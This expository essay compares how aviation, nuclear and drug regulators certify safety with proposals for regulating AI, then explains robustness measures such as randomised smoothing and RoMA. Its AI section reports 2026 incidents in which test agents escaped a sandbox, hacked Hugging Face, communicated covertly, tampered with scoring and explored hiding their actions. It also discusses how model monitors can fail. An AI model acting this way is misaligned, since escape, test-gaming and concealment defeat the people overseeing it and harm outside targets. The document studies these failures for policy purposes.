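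A failure condition exactly at the limit would occur on average once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 67 years to fly that long, so the failure might never occur while the type was in service. But if all 100 conditions were at the limit, the same fleet would have about three crashes every two years.

Regulators consider more than the probability of failure. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the FAA told designers to assume that any single failure could happen, as could any combination of failures that was not extremely improbable, and to show that the aircraft could still fly and land safely. The guidance listed several design techniques for achieving this and warned that one alone was seldom enough. The newer *AC 25.1309-1B* still covers how to calculate the average probability of failure per flight hour and how to justify the data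 and assumptions behind it.

Aviation regulators ask software makers to follow a standard called DO-178, which requires them to trace every requirement through to the finished code and its tests, with stricter checks for functions whose failure would be more dangerous. They do not ask for a failure probability, because software does not wear out or fail at random.

### Where the confidence in airliners comes from

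The sociologist John Downer argues in his book *Rational Accidents* that these calculations cannot be what justifies people's trust in airliners. A maker flies a new type for a few thousand hours before selling it, too few to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion. Laboratory tests simplify the world. When engineers fire dead birds into running engines, for instance, they have to choose the size, number and speed of the birds, and can always disagree about whether the test resembles a real flock. Calculations depend on engineers having thought of every way a system might fail.

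Yet airliners are extremely reliable. Downer attributes this to what the industry has learned from aircraft in service. Makers change their designs slowly, so most of what goes into a new aircraft has already flown for many millions of hours in older ones. Investigators study each crash, and makers and regulators correct the problems the investigators find. Passengers died in the accidents that provided this knowledge.

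The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, supports his case. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until metal fatigue split it open. De Havilland had tested a section for fatigue before the Comet entered service, but had first put the same section through a high-pressure strength test. That unintentionally made the metal more resistant to fatigue than the fuselages passengers flew in, so the fatigue test result was misleadingly reassuring.

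If Downer is right, other industries cannot become as confident in their safety as aviation is by copying its calculations. Airlines operate thousands of similar aircraft, while the world has a little over 400 power reactors of many designs. Reactor makers therefore learn much less from experience, and society could not tolerate the number of accidents it would take them to learn as much as aircraft makers have.

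One objection is that some new aircraft were safe from the start. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 and had no fatal crash until 2013, although it was the first Boeing airliner with electronic flight controls. This record is evidence against the view that engineers learn only from crashes, but it is weaker evidence against Downer's account, since Airbus had been flying airliners with such controls since 1988. Calculation is also useful even if the final number is inaccurate, because it makes engineers look for combinations of failures they might otherwise have missed.

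### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was the fourth generation of an aircraft that first flew in 1967. It had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. During development Boeing extended the software to low-speed flight and let it move the tail about four times as far. The final version relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

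FAA rules grade failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and only catastrophic ones have to meet the one-in-a-billion limit. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. According to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, Boeing did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

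Congress has long allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to the makers' own employees. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, and the makers' staff often know more about the aircraft. American airliners became very safe under this arrangement. With the MAX, however, the FAA let Boeing approve its own assessment of MCAS, including how bad a failure would be. Once Boeing had graded a failure as major, nobody had to show that the chance of one was below one in a billion.

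On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta repeatedly triggered MCAS until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a correction, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 and bringing the death toll to 346.

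China grounded the aircraft the next day, and most other countries followed before the FAA did on 13 March. Foreign regulators had generally accepted the FAA's certificates with limited checks, and the crashes made several of them less willing to. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS.

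Levy and Perl write that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has come from a failure of software certified under DO-178. That can be true only if "failure" means departing from the specification. MCAS moved the tail when its sensor indicated that the nose was too high, as Boeing had specified, but the specification was wrong. This closely fits Leveson's argument about requirements.

The 737 MAX also shows a weakness in relying on a long service record. Boeing could present it as a modest update of a familiar aircraft, and airlines wanted one that their 737 pilots could fly with little extra training. The older 737s did have a long record, but they had never carried the flight-control software added to the MAX.

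### Medicines before and after 1962

The first national drug law in the United States, passed in 1906, mainly punished false labels. A company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and the company had checked only the flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and selling it as a "solution" would have been legal.

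Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. It required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often with shortened or missing limbs. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly told the American manufacturer that its application was incomplete, partly because of reports of nerve damage. Each refusal restarted the FDA's 60-day review period. German doctors linked the drug to the birth defects in late 1961, and the American company later withdrew its application. By then it had given tablets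 to some 20,000 Americans through doctors who were supposedly testing them. The FDA knew of 17 affected births in the country.

The 1962 law that followed required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, with effectiveness shown through "adequate and well-controlled" studies. It also ended approval by default, made researchers obtain patients' consent, and made companies report side effects. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did help people sleep. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating the drug industry's prices and claims, and public alarm over thalidomide gave his bill the votes it needed. When the FDA applied the new standard to about 3,400 products approved under the old law, it found that roughly 1,050 did not work as claimed.

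### How a drug wins approval

Companies test a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then ask the FDA for permission to test it on people. Human testing normally goes through three phases before approval and may continue afterwards.

| Phase | Usual number of people | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | What dose can people take, and what does it do to the body? |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work, and what are the common side effects? |
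| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing treatment? |
| 4, after approval | Several thousand or more | What rarer or slower harms appear in ordinary use? |

In a typical phase 3 trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or a comparison treatment, and where possible neither patients nor doctors know who gets which. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a large difference in their outcomes is probably due to the drug. Aviation and nuclear regulators have no equivalent, because nobody can build two similar fleets and compare how often they crash.

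The FDA approves a drug when the evidence shows that its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular group of patients. It sets no general limit on how dangerous a medicine may be. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 1,000 but prevents 50 deaths among 1,000 people with an aggressive cancer. The FDA would probably approve it for them, but would not approve it for mild headaches. A single yearly limit on the risk from all drugs, like the one Starr proposed for reactors, would have to either ban the drug for the cancer patients or allow it for headaches.

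This method works well when the person taking the risk also gets the benefit and can refuse. The FDA can still make two kinds of mistake. If it approves a harmful drug, the victims may be identifiable and Congress may hold hearings. If it delays a good one, the people who die in the meantime are much harder to identify. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs without clearly improving their quality. Others replied that new drugs had become rarer in other countries too. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists made a complaint similar to Peltzman's, but more forcefully. In 1992 the FDA began approving some drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit, provided that companies confirmed the results later.

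Approval is provisional because a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that harms one in 10,000. Trials may also be too short. The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. In 2004 a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it. The difference emerged after about 18 months of use. By the time of the withdrawal, about 80 million people worldwide had taken the drug. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Doctors had not noticed the extra cases because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order further studies and label changes after a drug goes on sale.

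### What the three have in common

In all three fields, a company needs an outside agency's permission before it can open a reactor, sell an airliner or market a new drug. Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, aviation, medicines and food, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk while companies have to prove that they meet it. The histories of the three agencies suggest that the power to refuse permission matters more than a precise definition of acceptable risk. The NRC would not make its numerical risk standard a legal limit, the FAA's number rests on a guess, and the FDA has no number. With the 737 MAX, the FAA formally kept the power to refuse but left the crucial judgment to Boeing.

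Each agency has also had accidents to learn from. Behrens and Özcan observe that risk limits often came only after a disaster, as when Congress passed a dam safety law in 1978 after a series of failures. The amount of experience varies by field. Aviation regulators can study wreckage, flight recorders and tens of millions of flights a year. Drug regulators have data from vast numbers of patients, although it can be hard to tell people harmed by a drug from people who would have fallen ill anyway. Nuclear regulators have had only a few severe accidents to study, so they depend most on calculation.

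Finally, each approval covers a limited use. The NRC licenses a particular reactor at a particular site. The FAA's certificate for an aircraft sets limits on weight and speed, and pilots need specific training for each type of large airliner. The FDA approves a drug for stated conditions and doses. The limits on drugs are the easiest to cross, because doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, and about a fifth of American prescriptions in 2001 were for such uses. The FDA therefore controls the use of some drugs more tightly. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors, pharmacists and patients enrolled in a programme that required pregnancy tests and contraception for women who could become pregnant.

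## Is AI enough like these technologies for their methods to work?

People debating AI safety often compare AI with an older technology, usually to argue for or against regulation. Each comparison works only if AI resembles that technology in one particular way.

| Comparison | Conclusion people draw | What has to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jet engines | Engineers will make AI safe by gradual refinement | Early failures are small enough to learn from |
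| Electricity, the internet | Society will have decades to adapt | Harm comes mainly from widespread use |
| Medicines | Somebody independent should approve a model before release | A model does no harm before release and has a known use |
| Nuclear power | Governments should set limits and license operators | Somebody can tell whether a system is within the limits |

### Jet engines

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the methods behind current AI. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, an online post that quotes him at length, he compared worrying now about the alignment of superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects AI to become safe as cars and aircraft did, through "iterative refinement". Mistakes may hurt some people, he wrote, but they will not wipe out humanity. According to TechSpot, he also said in 2023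 that keeping AI research "under lock and key" would be a huge mistake.

Researchers may not yet know how to make a very capable AI system safe, but that does not mean it is impossible. Nobody in 1920 could have explained how to make a jet engine safe, yet modern ones rarely fail.

LeCun's comparison with jet aircraft is weaker as a reason not to worry yet. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he suggested that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so his forecast puts AI at the equivalent of the early 1930s, when thinking about the safety of the first flight would not have been very premature. In the same talk he credited both regulation and careful engineering for the safety of aircraft. Refining aircraft depended on investigators who published what went wrong and regulators who could ground a fleet, so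 the comparison supports having a regulator as much as it supports patience.

### A "normal technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

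In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Regulators also slow adoption. The FDA supervises medical devices that contain AI, and aviation authorities have held AI to their existing standards. Organisations tend to try a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, so if a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them from a shop, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

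This argument covers only harm that depends on organisations adopting AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption. To counter misuse, they rely on resilience, which means strengthening society's defences, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their own software. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first but later differ from those of earlier technologies. Forty years of slow electrification cannot settle that question, because electricity did not help develop better versions of itself, which AI might do.

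### Medicines

In October 2026 an article in the Observer proposed treating AI models like new drugs. AI companies could keep doing research at full speed while each new model waited for independent testing before release. The government could run the tests, or the companies could agree on common standards and pay outsiders to apply them.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, calls this sort of agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts that it would cause long waits for approval and put the US at a disadvantage to China, which he says will not adopt the same constraints. He also accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responds that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies. Kahn (2026) points out in *David Sacks says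 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

The restaurant example is not quite an answer to Sacks, because restaurants don't need approval for each new dish. His point about China is also doubtful, since China already requires security assessments and filings for some AI services. However, China's tests put much more weight on political content than American proposals do.

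Kapoor and Narayanan object on principle to requiring approval for each release. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harm nobody has yet seen, burdens people other than those who cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. A licensing regime for AI models could do all three, and they fear that governments would then extend it to each new digital technology. But drug approval does only the first, because Congress created it by ordinary legislation and the company that makes a harmful drug is responsible for the harm. A law against releasing models that escape their developer's control would also do only the first. The objection is much stronger when the harm comes from a criminal misusing a model that works as intended.

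The comparison with medicines also assumes that an untested product stays in the laboratory. A new compound cannot leave by itself, but in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A check before release would have come too late to prevent this. The actual drug system would handle this better than the simplified version in the debate, because American companies need the FDA's permission before they first give a drug to people, as well as before they sell it. An AI equivalent would be to require permission to run a dangerous test.

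### Nuclear power, and a warning from Paris

Behrens and Özcan chose nuclear power as one of their four comparisons because advanced AI could also do large, irreversible harm that is hard to predict and could cross borders. They acknowledge that no other industry shares all of AI's key features.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the comparison with these technologies for accidents but reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not to run unsafe power stations, because an accident would mainly harm the country that had it. They therefore see little reason for governments to compete by lowering AI safety standards. Their argument assumes that the damage from AI accidents stays within one country, which is doubtful after an American company's model hacked an Australian government website.

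They also think a system like the one that limits the spread of nuclear weapons would fail for AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium or a similar material, which is hard to obtain and can be monitored. The main techniques for building AI are public, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A delay of a few months may still help if defenders use it to repair their systems.

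At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together specialists from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI companies, civil society and the EU to discuss whether AI can copy those two industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the discussion under the heading "Beware the analogy". Some participants thought it would be hard to set a limit for frontier AI like aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because the systems are new and constantly changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and general-purpose systems could do harm in too many ways to estimate easily. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

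The summary does not attribute these opinions to anyone, so readers cannot tell whether the warning came from nuclear engineers or from companies that a limit would restrict.

### Little data and no fixed design

The reply about nuclear power is partly right, since regulators did not wait for a long record of meltdowns before they set limits. But engineers could estimate the risk from the failure records of parts such as pumps and generators. An AI model has no such parts, because none of the billions of numbers inside it has a failure rate of its own.

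Defenders of the comparison point out that early aviation lacked data too. But regulators set the one-in-a-billion limit only once they had accident rates to base it on.

Experience with AI accumulates much faster than it did with early aviation. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day and its maker replaces it every 90 days. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations will appear about once a day, and engineers can start correcting it within the week. A fault that occurs once in 10 billion has only about a 9% chance of appearing before the next version arrives. Gradual refinement can therefore work very well for common faults but hardly at all for rare ones.

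A model's safety record also starts over with each new version. Unlike a new aircraft built mostly from proven parts, a newly trained model may have lost an old fault and gained an unfamiliar one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and by mid-August the company had found that Astra, a model it had not yet released, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework.

### No single use to approve

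The FDA approves a drug for stated conditions, but the maker of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it. The usual reply is that regulators can approve particular uses instead. A company that sells software for reading X-rays can test it on X-rays, even if it runs on a general model. Narayanan and Kapoor add that most high-risk industries already have rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI.

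Approving AI for narrow uses is the most practical of the replies, but it is harder than it sounds. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it "predicted" in the tests were ones doctors were already treating.

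Approving particular uses also does nothing about uses that nobody submits for approval. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be elsewhere, such as in spam filters and browsers that block fake websites. That suits fraud, where such defences already exist, but is less reassuring for a new kind of attack that nobody has prepared for.

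### Tests that the product can cheat

AI developers, unlike engineers testing a jet engine, have to worry that somebody will search for the exact conditions in which their system fails, and that the system will interfere with the test. When outside investigators reviewed OpenAI's July tests, they found that agents meant to work separately had communicated and divided up the work. Some tried to interfere with the scoring, and others explored ways to conceal their actions, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*.

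The car industry has a partial precedent. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. But Volkswagen's engineers had designed the deception, whereas nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to cheat. Investigators could also find Volkswagen's deception by measuring the exhaust on the road.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an ordinary engineering problem. Testers can examine a model's internal workings, which they cannot do with a human suspect, and can use other AI systems to look for signs of deception. They can also layer defences so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. Even with these advantages, a clean result from a system that may have recognised the test is weaker evidence than a clean result from an engine.

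### Harm that nobody can undo

Most harm from AI so far has been recoverable for society as a whole, though not for a patient whose sepsis went unnoticed. After the July attack, Hugging Face cancelled the affected passwords and access keys, tightened its controls and reported the matter to the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It could do so partly because it was well equipped. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* describes a firm worth $4.5 billion with its own cybersecurity team, and suggests that a poorer target might have fared much worse. Booth (2026) makes a similar point about hospitals and power grids in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

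Safety regulation of older technologies relies on being able to withdraw a product. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX, and Merck withdrew Vioxx. An AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), nobody can recall the copies.

LeCun's comparison with jets depends most on whether people can recover from a failure and correct its cause. Engineers could refine jets because a crash killed only the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, so others could study the wreckage. People who fear losing control of a very capable AI system think the first serious failure might leave nobody able to build a corrected version. LeCun says mistakes will not go that far. He may be right, but the history of jets is not evidence for this, since no jet could have caused that kind of failure.

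Narayanan and Kapoor give a better reason to think there will be time to learn. Under what they call the continuity hypothesis, dangerous behaviour should become visible well before it does serious harm, so society has a chance to react.

### The summer of 2026

Both sides have treated the AI incidents of summer 2026 as confirming their views. LeCun blames people, saying in an interview reported in El Destape's *Está delirando* that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did what their makers had designed them to do, in an environment that OpenAI had not isolated properly. Three years earlier, Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (2023) quoted him as confident that people are "not stupid enough" to give vast power to systems they have not tested thoroughly in sandboxes (isolated test environments). OpenAI was testing its agents in a sandbox, as he had expected,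 but the test itself caused the harm.

Human error is a plausible explanation, but it isn't reassuring. Boeing also made a human error when it assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within seconds. If safe AI depends on every developer isolating every test correctly, developers' errors are part of the risk.

Many AI safety researchers saw the same events as a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while cybersecurity specialists mostly saw companies neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, side largely with the security specialists and argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated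 how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

They still think the incidents support the continuity hypothesis, because the agents were bad at covering their tracks and the public reacted strongly to fairly small harms. The reaction was strong, but the failures took longer to come to light than this suggests. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests, and nobody noticed for months, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. August (2026) recounts in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks before any outsider knew. Future agents may also be better at covering their tracks.

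Other critics think both sides make too much of the July attack. Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'* quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calling it "primarily a public-relations story" that advertised the power of OpenAI's products. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, notes that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products have, so the test showed something close to the worst case. He still found it worrying, because he expects the safeguards to fail sometimes and thinks developers meet each problem with "afterthought, rather than forethought". A company can profit from publicity about a real accident, so Thickstun's account of OpenAI's motives is weak evidence of how dangerous the agents were.

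### What carries over

An outside authority's power to refuse permission should transfer to AI most easily, because it does not depend on precise measurement. An AI regulator could judge the evidence for each stated use, as the FDA does with drugs, and refuse when that evidence was poor. It would need staff who understood the evidence, and the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests the risk of relying on the company for most of the expertise.

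Accident investigation also carries over to AI, and a version of it has begun. OpenAI published two technical reports on the July attack, which *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) treats as post-mortems. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own review. Aviation investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and flight recorders, but outsiders generally learn about AI failures only when a company cooperates.

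August, who audits AI systems, found that a university's chatbot was opening students' personal records that it did not need to answer their questions. The engineers fixed the fault but did not record it, because no rule required them to. August wants companies to register frontier models before use, report incidents within a legal deadline and give auditors access to their test environments. Reporting near misses would matter most for rare, severe failures, which are too harmful for developers to learn about by letting them happen.

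Stated limits can also work without a calculated risk, if they refer to something people can observe. The NRC's staff turned a goal about neighbours' deaths into limits on damage inside the plant. An AI company could similarly promise that no agent will reach the internet from a sealed test, and stop testing if one does. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when prices plunged within minutes, stock exchanges adopted a rule of this kind, which halts trading automatically when prices fall too far. Participants in Paris raised the difficulty of relating such limits to the risk that people care about. For example, a developer could keep every agent offline during tests and still release a dangerous model.

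Some methods for finding hazards also carry over to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI a method Leveson developed for other complex systems. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what, and with what information. They then ask how each instruction could cause a loss if somebody gave it wrongly, too late or not at all. For the July tests, one entry would be that nobody ordered the agents to stop, although staff had seen warning signs. The method needs no probabilities, so it can find a weakness without estimating how likely it is to matter.

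Methods for calculating failure rates in advance do not yet work for AI. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) argues that, before July, tests of hacking ability and the judgments of experts had indicated that frontier models could carry out such an attack. But nobody had a sound way to calculate how often agents would carry one out without instructions.

Adding more safeguards does not solve this, because AI safeguards, like backup generators, can fail from the same cause. A developer might use one copy of a model to watch another, but both copies have the same weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be separate from each other, but they found a way to communicate.

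## What does "robust" mean for an AI system, and how is it measured?

A robust AI system keeps performing well when its inputs or surroundings change. The change may come from unfamiliar conditions, a chance disturbance such as a scratched lens, or a person trying to make the system fail. Official standards call for robustness without specifying which of these kinds of change it covers. Researchers measure robustness to each kind differently, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

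### Changed conditions, random changes and attackers

Suppose software that reads road signs from a camera gives the label *f*(*x*) to a photograph *x*, whose correct label is *y*. To measure the effect of random or deliberate changes to the photograph, a tester has to choose which changes to allow, usually all those below a certain size. Let *x*′ be a changed version of *x*.

| Question | Formula | Result |
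|---|---|---|
| Does it work in conditions unlike its training data? | Probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*, for photographs drawn from the new conditions | An average error rate |
| Does it withstand small random changes? | Probability that *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*), for *x*′ drawn at random from the allowed changes | A probability of failure |
| Does it withstand an attacker? | Maximum, over every allowed *x*′, of a score that is 1 if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) and 0 otherwise | 1 if any allowed change works, 0 if none does |

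Suppose the developer trained the software on photographs taken in dry weather. The software misreads 1% of signs in dry weather and 30% in snow. If a tenth of the signs it has to read are in snow and the rest are in dry weather, its average error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%, nearly four times the rate in the dry-weather test.

Suppose the software reads one dry-weather photograph of a sign correctly, but one in 100,000 of the allowed changes would make it misread the sign. Its probability of failure under random change is only 0.00001, and a tester who tries 1,000 random changes has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. The software still fails the worst-case measure, because at least one allowed change causes a misreading and an attacker can search for it.

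Software that passes the worst-case measure also withstands random changes from the same allowed set. It may still fail on a snow-covered sign, because snow changes far more pixels than the set allows.

Changed conditions are the hardest of the three to guarantee robustness against, because the tester has to know what the new conditions will be. Levy and Perl's certificate for a self-braking car covers only the range of conditions tested, so they suggest adding a monitor that detects when conditions leave that range and makes the car carry out a simple, safe manoeuvre. That would help with heavy fog, but the monitor would also have to recognise conditions that its designers had not thought of.

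### Guarantees from random noise

An attacker can usually make an accurate image classifier give a photograph a different label by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defences, but stronger attacks defeated most of them (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). A failed attack shows only that one particular attack did not work, so Cohen and colleagues wanted a proof that no alteration below a certain size could change the label.

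Their method, randomised smoothing, turns the classifier's answer into a vote.

1. Make many copies of the photograph and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ.
2. Let the classifier label each copy.
3. Give the most common label as the answer.

If an attacker changes the original slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by the same small amount. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. Let *p*₁ be the winning label's share of the vote and *p*₂ the runner-up's. No change smaller than the radius *R* can alter the answer, where

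*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations above the average, below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. With noise of 0.5 and shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so *R* is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. A change of size 1 could at worst cut the winner's share from 99% to about 63%, which still wins the vote. A change of size 1.16 could cut it to 50%.

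The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of size 1 could alter one pixel value by the full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each. The guarantee can therefore exclude changes that nobody would notice. Brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour image by one step is a change of about 1.5, so a radius of 1.16 does not cover it, although the classifier would probably still get the picture right.

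Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Their best version for changes up to size 0.5 gave answers that were both correct and guaranteed for 49% of images, and their best version for changes up to size 3 did so for 12%. Guarantees against larger changes need more noise, which hides the picture, so the version built for size 3 correctly labelled only 44% of unaltered images, compared with 67% for the version built for size 0.5.

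They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the two vote shares alone. In practice the shares come from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a high stated probability, not with certainty. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes research showing limits to the method, and attempts to cover regions of other shapes, since ordinary noise protects only a ball-shaped region around each image.

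### RoMA and the bell curve

Engineers who certify aircraft parts usually worry more about chance faults than about attackers. *RoMA* (Robustness Measurement and Assessment; Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates how often random changes to the input will make a neural network fail. When failures are very rare, counting them directly would take too many samples, so RoMA estimates the rate from near misses.

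1. Make random changes to an image, typically a few hundred, all below a set size.
2. For each changed image, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, apply a standard mathematical transformation and check again. If they still do not, report no result.
4. Use the average and standard deviation to calculate how often a score would exceed a chosen limit.

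In their worked example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 changed copies of one image. The scores for wrong labels averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. They ignored mistakes with scores below 0.6, because a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low. That limit is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gives a robustness score of 95.91%. At that score, about one random change in 24 would produce a confident mistake.

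The score depends heavily on the choice of limit. With the same image and copies, a limit of 0.5 would give a score of about 51%, and a limit of 0.7 about 99.97%.

RoMA also depends on the scores following a normal distribution, which lets it estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in a modest sample. The scores for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images met this condition before the transformation, though many more did afterwards. Checking a few hundred scores can show that most fit the curve, but it reveals little about the extreme end, where one-in-a-billion failures would be. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling could miss a narrow set of dangerous inputs and so lead to an unsafe system being certified.

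The best evidence for RoMA comes from small networks, where researchers can calculate the exact answer. On 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1% of the exact figures, and it took under 16 minutes while the exact method took hours. That accuracy is enough to tell a 95% score from an 85% one, but it does not show that RoMA could confirm that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion, which is ten million times smaller than the 1% margin of error.

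Levy and Katz leave out attacks, arguing that a widely used system, such as one in aerospace, is more likely to meet random disturbances than inputs designed by an attacker. That is reasonable for a sensor on an aircraft's wing, but anyone can write to a public chatbot, including attackers.

### Why language is harder than images

Both methods assume that a small change to an input doesn't change its meaning. This is usually true of pixels but often false of words. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses it, while a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning. A guarantee covering every text within a few letters of the original would include some texts that should get a different answer and leave out most paraphrases. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can refuse or comply in many different ways, so somebody has to judge each answer.

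RoMA needs scores to follow a bell curve, but they often don't when testers add typing errors. Even so, Levy and Perl report that its estimate was very close in one comparison using typing errors, at 94.44% against a true figure of 94.61%. They also found that the scores usually follow a bell curve when testers replace words with others of similar meaning. RoMA may therefore give useful estimates for language models, but it cannot always give a guarantee.

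### Counting successful attacks

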